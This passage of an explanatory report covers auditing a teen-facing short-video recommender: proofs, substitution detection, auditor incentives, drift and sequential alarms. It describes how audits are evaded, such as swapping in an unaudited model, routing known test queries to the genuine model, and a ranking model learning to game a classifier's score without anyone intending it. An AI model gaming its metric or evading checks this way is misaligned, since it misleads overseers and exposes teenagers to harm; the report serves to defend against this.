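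An auditor who uses donated data has to ask for consent and protect the donors' privacy. Distressed teenagers are unlikely to volunteer, as in a staged rollout. Five hundred donors are also far too few to test the repeat-exposure limit, which takes about 30,000 accounts. Their data can show whether the public receives the audited system, but not whether that system meets the limits.

Two sources rarely match perfectly even when the platform is honest, because settings differ between users and new videos keep arriving. If honest mismatches occur at rate $e$ and the platform alters a share $\gamma$ of its answers, the mismatch rate becomes

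$$\gamma(1-e)+(1-\gamma)e$$

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested their method on a standard dataset about people's incomes, where 5.8% of answers mismatched even when the platform was honest. By cross-checking 127 of 750 queries, they detected manipulation 70% of the time. At the same mismatch rate, a platform that removed 1 recommendation in 100,000 would raise mismatches from 5.8% to 5.8009%, which no auditor would notice. Comparing feeds can therefore expose a substituted ranking model, which changes many recommendations, but not the careful removal of a few clips.

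The auditor must also estimate the honest mismatch rate without the platform's help. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a platform that can influence that estimate could pass off its manipulation as ordinary noise.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment lets an auditor check that a model file hasn't changed. The platform runs the file through a hash function and publishes the resulting short code. If anyone later alters the file, it will no longer produce the same code. The commitment should also cover the filters and settings, because changing these can alter the feed even if the model stays the same.

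A commitment shows that the platform still has the audited model, but not that its servers use it. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) formally describes a platform that shows the auditor a fair model and then switches to a more accurate but potentially unfair one.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting the platform prove that the committed model produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the model's weights. In 2023 the computer scientist Daniel Kang demonstrated such a proof for Twitter's ranking algorithm, according to Fortune (2023).

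Kang and others then built ZkAudit, described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024). The company first commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor then chooses a calculation, and the company returns the result with a proof that the calculation used the committed model and data. The paper reports a test on a small film recommender with 6,040 users and 3,706 films.

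In one test, the calculation estimated an item's rank among the others to check whether the recommender was suppressing it. The proofs cost $0.42 for an estimate within five percentage points and $10.59 for one within one point. A more demanding audit, which trained the recommender twice to measure the effect of a change, cost $8,456. Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one, and took about 10 milliseconds.

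The $10.59 audit used 14,979 samples, or about $0.0007 per sample. If each sample is one scored item and the short-video platform scores 500 candidates for every recommendation, proving 300,000 recommendations would cost about $106,000. The real cost would probably be much higher, because a commercial ranking model is far larger than the film recommender. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) note in *ZKTorch* that a general-purpose method could take hundreds of hours to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Their system was up to six times as fast as an earlier general-purpose one. *zkComposer* (2026) divides a proof into independent parts that computers can work on at the same time.

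The platform could commit to a record of all its live recommendations, then prove that only a random sample, picked by the auditor after the commitment, came from the audited model. If 5% of the recommendations came from a different model, 59 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the platform used the different model for only 1,000 of its 10 million teenage accounts, the auditor would need about 30,000 checks for the same chance.

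These proofs don't measure harm, so the platform could produce an equally valid one for a model that recommended a self-harm video to every teenager. A proof can't establish that the test accounts behaved like real teenagers or that reviewers labelled the videos correctly. If the platform feeds the model a false safety label, the proof shows only that the model used it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues add that their system doesn't protect against tampering with the training data, and that it reveals the model's architecture.

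Trusted hardware is an alternative that needs fewer resources. A secure part of a chip runs the model and certifies which software ran. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider it promising, but it works only if the platform adopts it and the auditor trusts the manufacturer. It also doesn't show whether the model's outputs are harmful.

### Lessons from substituted language models

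People who pay for access to a language model also need to know which version they are getting, because a seller can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text from four models from text produced by compressed versions of them. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Statistical comparisons of many answers worked better for some models, but less well when the seller substituted only some of the answers. A seller can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

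Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, identify models by asking them for random numbers, because each model produces a different pattern of numbers. When a seller sent 30% of requests to a substitute, the method detected it 85% of the time for pairs of models that were different enough, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because they had compressed it or run it differently. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish substitution from honest changes in settings, which tend to shift all the answers a little. Partial substitution adds some answers that remain unusual for the advertised model.

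The general approach transfers to recommenders better than the tools do. Zhang and colleagues' method needs a trusted copy of the model and many independent answers to the same request. A recommender's answers aren't independent, because feeds leave out videos already seen and each request changes the account's history. To get around this, an auditor could keep the approved version in a secure room, give it the same histories as fresh accounts on the live app, and compare how the two systems order harmless videos, such as 20 recipe clips. A platform would have little reason to tamper with these. A difference would be a reason to investigate, but honest updates would also cause differences. Even a perfect match would confirm only which version is running, and a match on recipes wouldn't reveal a special rule for self-harm videos.

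### A lower score with the same harm

A platform can also run the audited system honestly and still improve its score more than its feed. Reuters reported an example from advertising, republished by Carrier Management (2025). According to internal documents, Meta feared that Japan would make it verify all its advertisers' identities. Regulators there were using Meta's public Ad Library to look for scams. Meta's staff found the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. By the end, staff had found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. Japan didn't introduce the requirement.

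Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said there was nothing misleading about this, because the company had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Removing the ads did protect people, but once Meta had cleaned up the results of particular searches, those searches were poor evidence about the scams that remained. Auditors should therefore publish their definition of harm and their limits, but keep secret their search terms, code words and how their test accounts behave.

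Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, analyse a less visible way to improve a score. The same self-harm clip may exist in several versions, with different captions or thumbnails. A classifier might score a version 0.85 if its caption contains a known code word, and 0.10 if the caption is innocent. If the audit measures the average score of what the feed shows, the platform can pass by showing the lower-scoring version. A ranking model trained to avoid high scores might learn to do this without anyone intending it.

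In their notation, the audit score is

$$M=\sum_v x_v\,m(v)$$

where $x_v$ is the share of impressions that go to version $v$, and $m(v)$ is the classifier's score for that version, from 0 to 1. Their repair, the "semantic envelope", puts equivalent versions in a group and gives each one the highest score in its group. Both versions of the clip then score 0.85, so the platform gains nothing by swapping them.

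The repair also puts a ceiling on harm. If every harmful group has a version that scores at least $\alpha$ (the coverage), each harmful impression adds at least $\alpha$ to the total. The harmful share of impressions, $H$, therefore can't exceed the repaired score divided by $\alpha$:

$$H\le\frac{M_{\text{env}}}{\alpha}$$

With an audit limit of 0.20 and a coverage of 0.85, the ceiling on the share of harmful impressions is 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%. With direct scoring, a harmful impression might add only 0.10, the lowest score of any harmful version. The ceiling is then 0.20/0.10, or 200%, which is uninformative because the share cannot exceed 100%.

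Burnat and Davidson tested the repair on an invented catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful ones, with two versions of each harmful item. They simulated a platform that chose the most profitable feed permitted by the limit of 0.20:

| Scoring method | Harmful share of the simulated feed |
|---|---|
| Each version's own score | 100% |
| Average score of the group | 14.6% |
| Highest score in the group | 7.4% |

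Across 500 random catalogues, the harmful share averaged 100% with direct scoring and 11.6% with the repair. All these tests were synthetic. Even when Burnat and Davidson used real examples of hate speech, they made up the scores and the platform's gains. The results show that the loophole can be large, but not that any platform uses it.

The proof covers every way a platform could divide impressions among the listed versions, but it assumes that the list is complete, that all the versions in a group are equally harmful, and that the auditor has labelled each group correctly. If some labels are wrong, the ceiling rises by the share of impressions that go to mislabelled versions. A low average error rate isn't enough protection, because the platform could show mainly the mislabelled versions. Sampling error would add uncertainty.

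Coverage is a particular problem for coded clips. If the classifier gives every version of one harmful clip a score of 0.05 or less, the ceiling is at least 0.20/0.05, or 4.0, which is again too high to be informative. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such groups separately as uncertified.

The 23.5% ceiling is also much too high for a rare harm, since it is 23,500 times the overall limit of 1 in 100,000 in the running example. Lowering it to that limit would require an average score below 0.0000085, but even the harmless items in the invented catalogue score between 0.05 and 0.14. An auditor can still use the grouping. When the classifier flags one version of a clip, reviewers should judge every version in the group and count all the impressions of those they confirm as harmful. If someone has put a recovery video in the wrong group, reviewers can clear it.

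### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A sound test is of little use if the auditor would rather not report a failure. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the existing system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Independent engineers repeated the measurements and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often one just below it.

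The researchers changed the audit system for about half the plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants by lottery and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, and in the second year the most accurate auditors earned more. Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than which firms took part.

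Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

There are reasonable arguments for having platforms pay for their own audits. The company that creates the risk bears the cost, and it can afford specialists whom a regulator may struggle to hire. Large accounting firms also have more to lose from a scandal than small pollution auditors do, so the 29% figure for false audits may not apply to platforms. The DSA also gives some protection by banning fees that depend on the audit's result. But Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they could lose their certification for doing so. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the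 companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

The strongest argument for platform-paid audits is that platforms should bear the cost, but they can do that without choosing the auditor. They could pay into a fund, and a regulator could appoint auditors and pay them from it. An auditor would then have less reason to build a reputation for leniency. However, a government could pick an auditor who would pressure a platform over political content. A lottery among qualified auditors would reduce that risk, though less so if only three or four firms were qualified.

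Rotating auditors is a weaker remedy. Gujarat barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common. An auditor who has to leave one client still wants to attract others, and the plant chooses the replacement. Rotation can bring in someone who questions old assumptions, but each new auditor of a recommender has to learn a large and changing system.

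A publicly funded auditor doesn't depend on the platform's money. Public funding needn't be expensive, since the two main tests in the running example would cost about $105,000 with a classifier, excluding the cost of building the tests and running the models. But politicians can cut the auditor's budget, and taxpayers would be paying to check a private product. A fund financed by platforms, with auditors appointed by lottery, is better for routine audits.

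A platform can prepare for the test even when its auditor is independent. Gujarat's auditors scheduled their visits in advance even under the new system, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly just for the visit.

Repeating part of the auditors' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would be a good use of public money. For a rare harm, though, repeating a random 20% may not be enough. If an auditor reported no harmful recommendations when there were three, a second team that relabelled a random fifth of the sample would have about a 49% chance of finding at least one. It would be better for the team to run the classifier again and judge every video it flags.

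## Keeping the finding valid after launch

An audit describes the feed as it was during the test. The short-video platform could legitimately pass an audit on Monday and exceed both limits by Friday without launching anything new. Drift is any change in the model, videos, users or settings after testing that alters the harm rate.

### Four sources of drift

Retraining can change a feed within minutes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender built at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that keeps learning while people use it. About every minute, it sends the live service new values for the numbers that describe individual users and items. It sends the weights shared by all users once a day because they change more slowly. In a simulation with advertising data, predictions improved slightly as the interval between updates shrank from five hours to 30 minutes, which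 gives companies a commercial reason to update quickly.

Some parts of recommenders now update even faster. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Instagram Reels, Meta's short-video feed, new descriptions of videos reach an early ranking stage in about 20 seconds, down from about five minutes. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a recommender that updates its live model every ten minutes. The Netflix homepage model in *GenPage* (2026) is slower and learns from new data once a day.

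When a model updates this quickly, a hash of its file would be out of date almost at once. Monolith saves a complete copy of its training state only once a day, so a platform that worked the same way might be unable to rebuild the version that recommended a self-harm clip between saves. The auditor should ask the platform to keep the audited version permanently and to record a version number with every impression.

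New content can raise the harm rate even if the model doesn't change, for instance when uploaders adopt a code word that the filter doesn't detect. Instagram's early ranking stage used to be unable to properly score about 4% of videos because it had no stored description of them. It now scores every video, and engagement with new ones has risen by 5–6%. This helps new creators, but reviewers have had the least time to check the newest videos.

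Users change their behaviour in response to outside events, such as exams or a celebrity's death, and in response to the feed itself. A teenager who receives more sad videos watches more of them, and the next update treats the extra viewing as evidence of interest. Liu and colleagues designed Monolith to pass such feedback to the model quickly. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites an argument that an effective model should change the world, in which case some drift would be a sign that the system is working.

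Changes to settings and filters can have the most abrupt effects. If the platform's filter stops 95% of self-harm videos and an engineer switches it off by mistake, the harm rate rises twentyfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000.

| Source of drift | Typical speed | How to check for it | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Seconds to a day | Run the audited model on today's requests and videos | Return to the last version that passed |
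| New content | Hours to weeks | Run today's model on the videos saved at the audit | Update the filter, and hold back similar new clips for review |
| User behaviour | Days to months | Compare real accounts with test accounts whose behaviour never changes | Limit repetition in the feed |
| Settings and filters | Seconds | Compare the current settings with the audited ones | Restore the audited settings |

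### A sudden failure on Instagram

On 26 February 2025, Instagram users reported seeing gore and violence in their Reels feeds. Some saw it even with the app's Sensitive Content Control at its strictest setting (PetaPixel, *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users*, 2025). Meta apologised the next day and said it had fixed an error that made Reels recommend videos it shouldn't have. The problem was worldwide, but the number of people affected was unclear (The Korea Times, *Meta fixes error that flooded Instagram Reels with violent videos*, 2025).

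Meta didn't explain the cause, but many of the videos carried a "sensitive content" label, according to CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content*. Meta's systems had apparently recognised those videos, so the fault may have been in how the recommender used the labels. An audit before launch could have confirmed that the filter worked when tested, but couldn't have prevented someone from breaking it later.

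Fixing the error didn't remove the videos. Between February and April 2025, CBS News identified more than 600 Instagram accounts that posted short clips of real-world violence. A platform should therefore measure the harm rate after repairing a broken filter, because the rate may already have been too high before the filter broke.

### Repeating an old audit

Gradual drift is harder to document, because researchers have to compare results from different years. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier studies of how TikTok personalises its feed. The main study was more than three and a half years old. The work took about nine person-months over five months.

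They ran pairs of new accounts in January and February 2025. One account in each pair served as a comparison, and the other differed in one respect, such as its location, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked videos or followed their creators. Each account was to watch 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

Some of the earlier results held up. Location still had a strong effect, and about 36% of the videos shown to accounts with set interests matched those interests, within the 30–50% found before. Other results changed. In the earlier studies, following creators had influenced the feed most, but now watching videos did. Two accounts that behaved identically received feeds only about 10% similar, compared with 35% in the main earlier study. Watching more than 75% of a video had once made little further difference, but now accounts that watched videos four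 times over received noticeably more on the same subjects.

The choice of metric could alter these conclusions. When similarity was measured as the share of hashtags that two videos had in common, feeds in different countries were roughly a tenth as similar as feeds in the same country. A looser metric counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag or if one hashtag contained another. By that metric, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80–90% within one, so location seemed to matter much less.

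A third metric was popularity, since personalised feeds tend to move towards less popular videos. Average view counts fell by only 2% for accounts that watched random videos for longer, compared with 38% for the comparison accounts. Longer watching would seem not to personalise the feed if popularity were the only metric, although it appeared to have the strongest effect when measured by hashtags.

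Mosnar and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the change came from TikTok's algorithm. The earlier researchers hadn't published the videos their accounts received, and their code was incomplete or missing. One study had relied on interest in a sports event that was long over. TikTok also banned five of the new accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards.

The records that TikTok later supplied left out the likes and follows of most accounts. They were also missing from the records of ordinary users who used only the website, so the website may not have registered them. That could explain why following seemed to have a weaker effect, but so could a change in TikTok's algorithm or in the videos it had to recommend.

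### Separating the model from the videos

An auditor who compares this year's result with last year's has changed both the model and the videos. To separate them, the auditor can test each model on each set of videos, using the same account behaviour and settings throughout. The results for the platform in the running example might look like this:

| Harmful recommendations per 100,000 | Videos saved at the audit | Today's videos |
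|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Today's model | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The harm rate has tripled since the audit, from 0.8 to 2.4, because both the videos and the model have changed. Some videos now contain a code word that didn't exist at the time of the audit, and the current model has learned to promote them. Neither change would have raised the rate much alone, so either blocking the code word or returning to the audited model would help. An auditor who knew only these two rates couldn't choose between the repairs.

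Distinguishing 0.8 from 2.4 takes about a million recommendations for each of the four results. At 4 cents each, the comparison would cost about $160,000, so it makes sense only after an alarm. The comparison also depends on saved material, so at the end of every audit the platform should archive the model, settings, videos and safety labels, except any videos it must legally delete. The auditor should keep the test accounts' instructions, the reviewers' labels and the code that calculated the results.

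### Monitoring the live feed

Monitoring needs a fixed set of test accounts and a fresh random sample of what real teenagers receive. The fixed set might contain 1,000 accounts, many of which linger on sad videos. Every week, the auditor restores them to the same starting point on a private copy of the current system and records their feeds. If 40 of them received five or more self-harm videos in the original audit and 90 do now, the cause is probably a change in the model, the videos or the settings, because the accounts' behaviour hasn't changed.

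A fixed set of test accounts becomes outdated as slang and viewing habits change, and the platform may learn to recognise the accounts. The auditor can replace a tenth of them each month and run the old and new accounts side by side for a few weeks to check that they give similar results.

The auditor uses the random sample to monitor the overall limit. Each day, after the platform seals its exposure log, the auditor draws one impression from each of 100,000 accounts. At 4 cents an impression, this costs $4,000 a day, or about $1.5 million a year. If harm rises in this sample but stays level in the fixed accounts, real teenagers may be using the app differently, or the harm may be in videos that the fixed accounts don't reach.

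An alarm should respond only to harm, because new songs and jokes change a feed every day and a test for any change would go off almost constantly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for a warning only when a chosen measure of risk has risen significantly.

### Why daily tests need a different alarm

At the overall limit of 1 in 100,000, the daily sample contains one harmful impression on average. If the auditor raises an alarm whenever a day's sample contains four or more, chance alone will trigger it on 1.9% of days. That is about seven false alarms a year, and the platform would soon stop taking them seriously.

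A sequential test combines the evidence from all the days so far and allows for repeated checks. The auditor compares two explanations, that the rate is at the limit and that it has tripled. After $t$ days with a total of $x$ harmful impressions, the likelihood ratio measures how much better the second explanation fits. Its logarithm is

$$\Lambda=\ln\frac{e^{-3t}(3t)^x}{e^{-t}t^x}=x\ln 3-2t$$

Each harmful impression adds about 1.1 to the score, and each day subtracts 2. If the rate has tripled, the sample contains three harmful impressions a day on average, so the score grows by about 1.3 a day. The auditor raises an alarm when the score reaches $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, which takes roughly three days at that pace. If the rate is still at the limit, the score falls by 0.9 a day on average.

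The threshold works because, when the rate is at the limit, the likelihood ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole monitoring period, even if the auditor checks every day. The rule of four harmful impressions would take about as long to detect a tripled rate, but it would raise seven false alarms a year.

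The test raises an alarm sooner when the rate rises more. If the filter failed completely and the rate rose twentyfold, the alarm would come after about four hours, as long as the auditor checked the sample throughout the day. If the rate only doubled, it would take more than two weeks. Checking a million impressions a day would detect a tripled rate in about seven hours, but would cost $40,000 a day.

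The simple version becomes very slow to detect an increase on a feed that runs for months. After 100 days at the limit, the score would be around −90, and a tripled rate would need more than 70 days to raise it to 3. The auditor can avoid this by resetting the score to zero whenever it falls below zero. The 5% guarantee then no longer applies, but with a threshold of $\ln 1000$, or 6.9, false alarms would be at least 1,000 days apart on average. The auditor would detect a tripled rate in about six days.

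Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, also limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole period. They use a few human labels to correct the errors in many machine labels. This would suit tracking the share of a common output, such as sad videos, but a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would be too small to detect given the uncertainty of the correction.

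Their alarm also depends on the average risk since monitoring began, so it can be slow to go off if the risk rises later. Suppose the limit is one harmful impression in 100,000 and the auditor tolerates one extra. If the rate stays at the limit for 100 days and then triples, the average won't exceed two in 100,000 for another 100 days.

### Lessons from vaccine monitoring

US health authorities have used sequential tests for years to check new vaccines for side effects. They often use a version called MaxSPRT, which doesn't require them to guess in advance how much a vaccine raises the risk. According to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, MaxSPRT uses the increase that best fits the data and compares the resulting score with a threshold that allows for the planned number of checks.

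The Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American monitoring network, had an early problem that a platform could easily repeat. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the network's staff tried weekly sequential tests on two whooping cough vaccines. The older vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, contrary to earlier studies. Recorded seizure rates had changed over time, most likely because the network had become better at collecting data.

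If the platform improves its self-harm classifier, the measured harm rate will rise even if the feed stays the same. The auditor should run the old and new classifiers on the same impressions before switching, then restart the test. Sequential methods also assume that earlier data don't change, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out. If reviewers later change their decisions about disputed videos, the auditor has to recalculate the score rather than add the corrections to today's count.

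### Who can reverse a release

An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. When the score reaches 3, the platform should pause updates and have reviewers examine the cases within a day. With resets, false alarms at this level might be only 20 days apart on average, but a short pause does little damage. When the score reaches 6.9, the platform should return to the last version that passed. The safety team should be able to do this without the product team's permission, and the auditor should be able to require it.

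The platform has to keep the older version ready to run and test it regularly on current videos, since its filter may miss new code words too.

A new audit should follow a confirmed alarm, a serious incident, any change outside the range the auditor approved, or a year without an audit. These audits would be in addition to the reassessments the law already requires.

### Approving changes in advance

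Auditors cannot fully audit every update to a model that changes each minute. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application, and may later make the changes described in the plan without applying again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains these plans, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

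A plan lists specific changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks, separately and together. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, it must record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer tests each new version against both the original device and the previous version, so small declines can't add up unnoticed. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA can take legal action, including seizing the device.

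The makers of Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a lung disease, have already updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for accuracy as the original and do no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

A plan for the new ranking model might look like this:

| Planned change | Permitted range | Required test |
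|---|---|---|
| Continuous updates from new viewing data | Same code, data sources and ranking weights as the audited version | An automatic test every hour with known self-harm clips, plus the daily random sample |
| Weekly retraining of the shared weights | Same model design and same predicted reactions | Before release, a silent comparison with the audited version on 790,000 identical requests, plus the fixed test accounts |
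| Adjusted ranking weights | Each weight within 10% of its audited value | The same tests as for weekly retraining |
| Stricter self-harm filters and newly blocked code words | Any, with immediate effect | Within a week, a check that the feed still shows at least 95% as many recovery videos as the audited version |
| A new objective, a looser filter, another language or younger users | None | A new audit before release |

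If a continuous update fails its hourly test, the platform returns to the last version that passed. Up to an hour of untested updates could still reach teenagers, a weakness that testing every version before release would avoid. Medical devices mostly avoid this problem because manufacturers generally lock them after approval, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI. The FDA will consider plans with automatic updates, but recommends clear limits on the range of those updates.

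A company could also try to get around the plan's limits by splitting a large change into many small ones. The permitted range for each ranking weight is therefore measured from the audited value, so ten changes of 5% in the same direction would violate the plan. Two permitted changes might still do harm together, so the weekly comparison has to test the whole system with all its current changes.

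A plan that is too vague permits almost any change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an FDA plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the EU's AI Act also exempts changes that a provider defined at the first assessment, but doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. An auditor should reject any entry in the plan without a numerical range or test.

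### Reports from people who see the harm

Drug and vaccine regulators collect reports of adverse events, which are harms that the product may or may not have caused. A platform could accept similar reports from teenagers, parents, schools and doctors. For each report, it would save the videos shown, the model version and the settings before any of them changed. It would send the most serious cases, such as a suicide attempt after repeated exposure to harmful videos, to the auditor and the regulator within a day.

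User reports can come from all 2 billion daily impressions, not just the 100,000 in the sample. If users reported 1% of the 20,000 harmful impressions, the platform would receive 200 reports a day. If the harm rate tripled, it would receive 600, and the increase would be obvious within hours. But a news story about the app could have the same effect, so the platform should respond to a surge by checking the feed immediately, before anyone reverses a release.

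User reports are a poor way to measure how common harm is, because most people don't make them. A distressed teenager who keeps watching self-harm videos may never flag one. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, studied a month of records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou and found that only about 29% of users gave negative feedback on even one video. Among those who did, 60% flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the videos they saw.

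Reports can also miss gradual decline. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's adverse-event database can't capture a slow loss of performance in medical AI, because that isn't a reportable event. Similarly, no teenager would notice that sad videos had risen from 4% of the feed to 6% over three months. The weekly run of the fixed test accounts could detect that increase.

### A filter with a statistical guarantee

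De Toni and colleagues used negative feedback to limit unwanted recommendations directly. Their method, conformal risk control, gives every video a score for each user and removes those below a threshold. To set the threshold, the platform uses past records from $n$ users to calculate $\hat R(\lambda)$, the average share of unwanted videos that would remain in a user's recommendations at threshold $\lambda$. It then chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

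$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable share. The second term allows for the next user being worse than those in the records. With 1,000 users and a limit of 1%, the average in the records must be no more than about 0.9%. The expected share of unwanted videos for a new user is then at most 1%, whichever ranking model the platform uses.

Removing videos can leave too few to fill the feed. De Toni and colleagues therefore replaced the removed videos with ones the user had already watched and not flagged. In tests on the Kuaishou data, this method kept unwanted videos within the chosen limits and preserved ranking quality better than removal alone.

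The guarantee holds only if new users and videos resemble those in the records. De Toni and colleagues saw it fail when they reused every video that the user had already seen and not flagged. Some users skipped a video the first time and flagged it the second, so the records made these videos look safer than they were. The guarantee held again when the researchers reused only videos that the user had watched for at least some time.

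Drift on a live platform could break the guarantee in the same way. Suppose uploaders adopt a new code word, and clips containing it score high enough to pass the filter. The harm rate triples, but calculations from the old records still give the same threshold and the same reassuring result. De Toni and colleagues assume that users' preferences stay stable, and recommend updating the threshold as new data arrive. A weekly update would still leave the filter up to a week behind. The filter also removes some of the evidence needed to update it, because users can't flag videos they never see.

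Even without drift, the method couldn't replace the limits in the running example. A limit of 1 in 100,000 needs records from at least 99,999 users, even if none of their recommendations were unwanted. The guarantee also covers only the average, so the filter could meet it even if all the harm fell on 1,000 of the 10 million teenagers.
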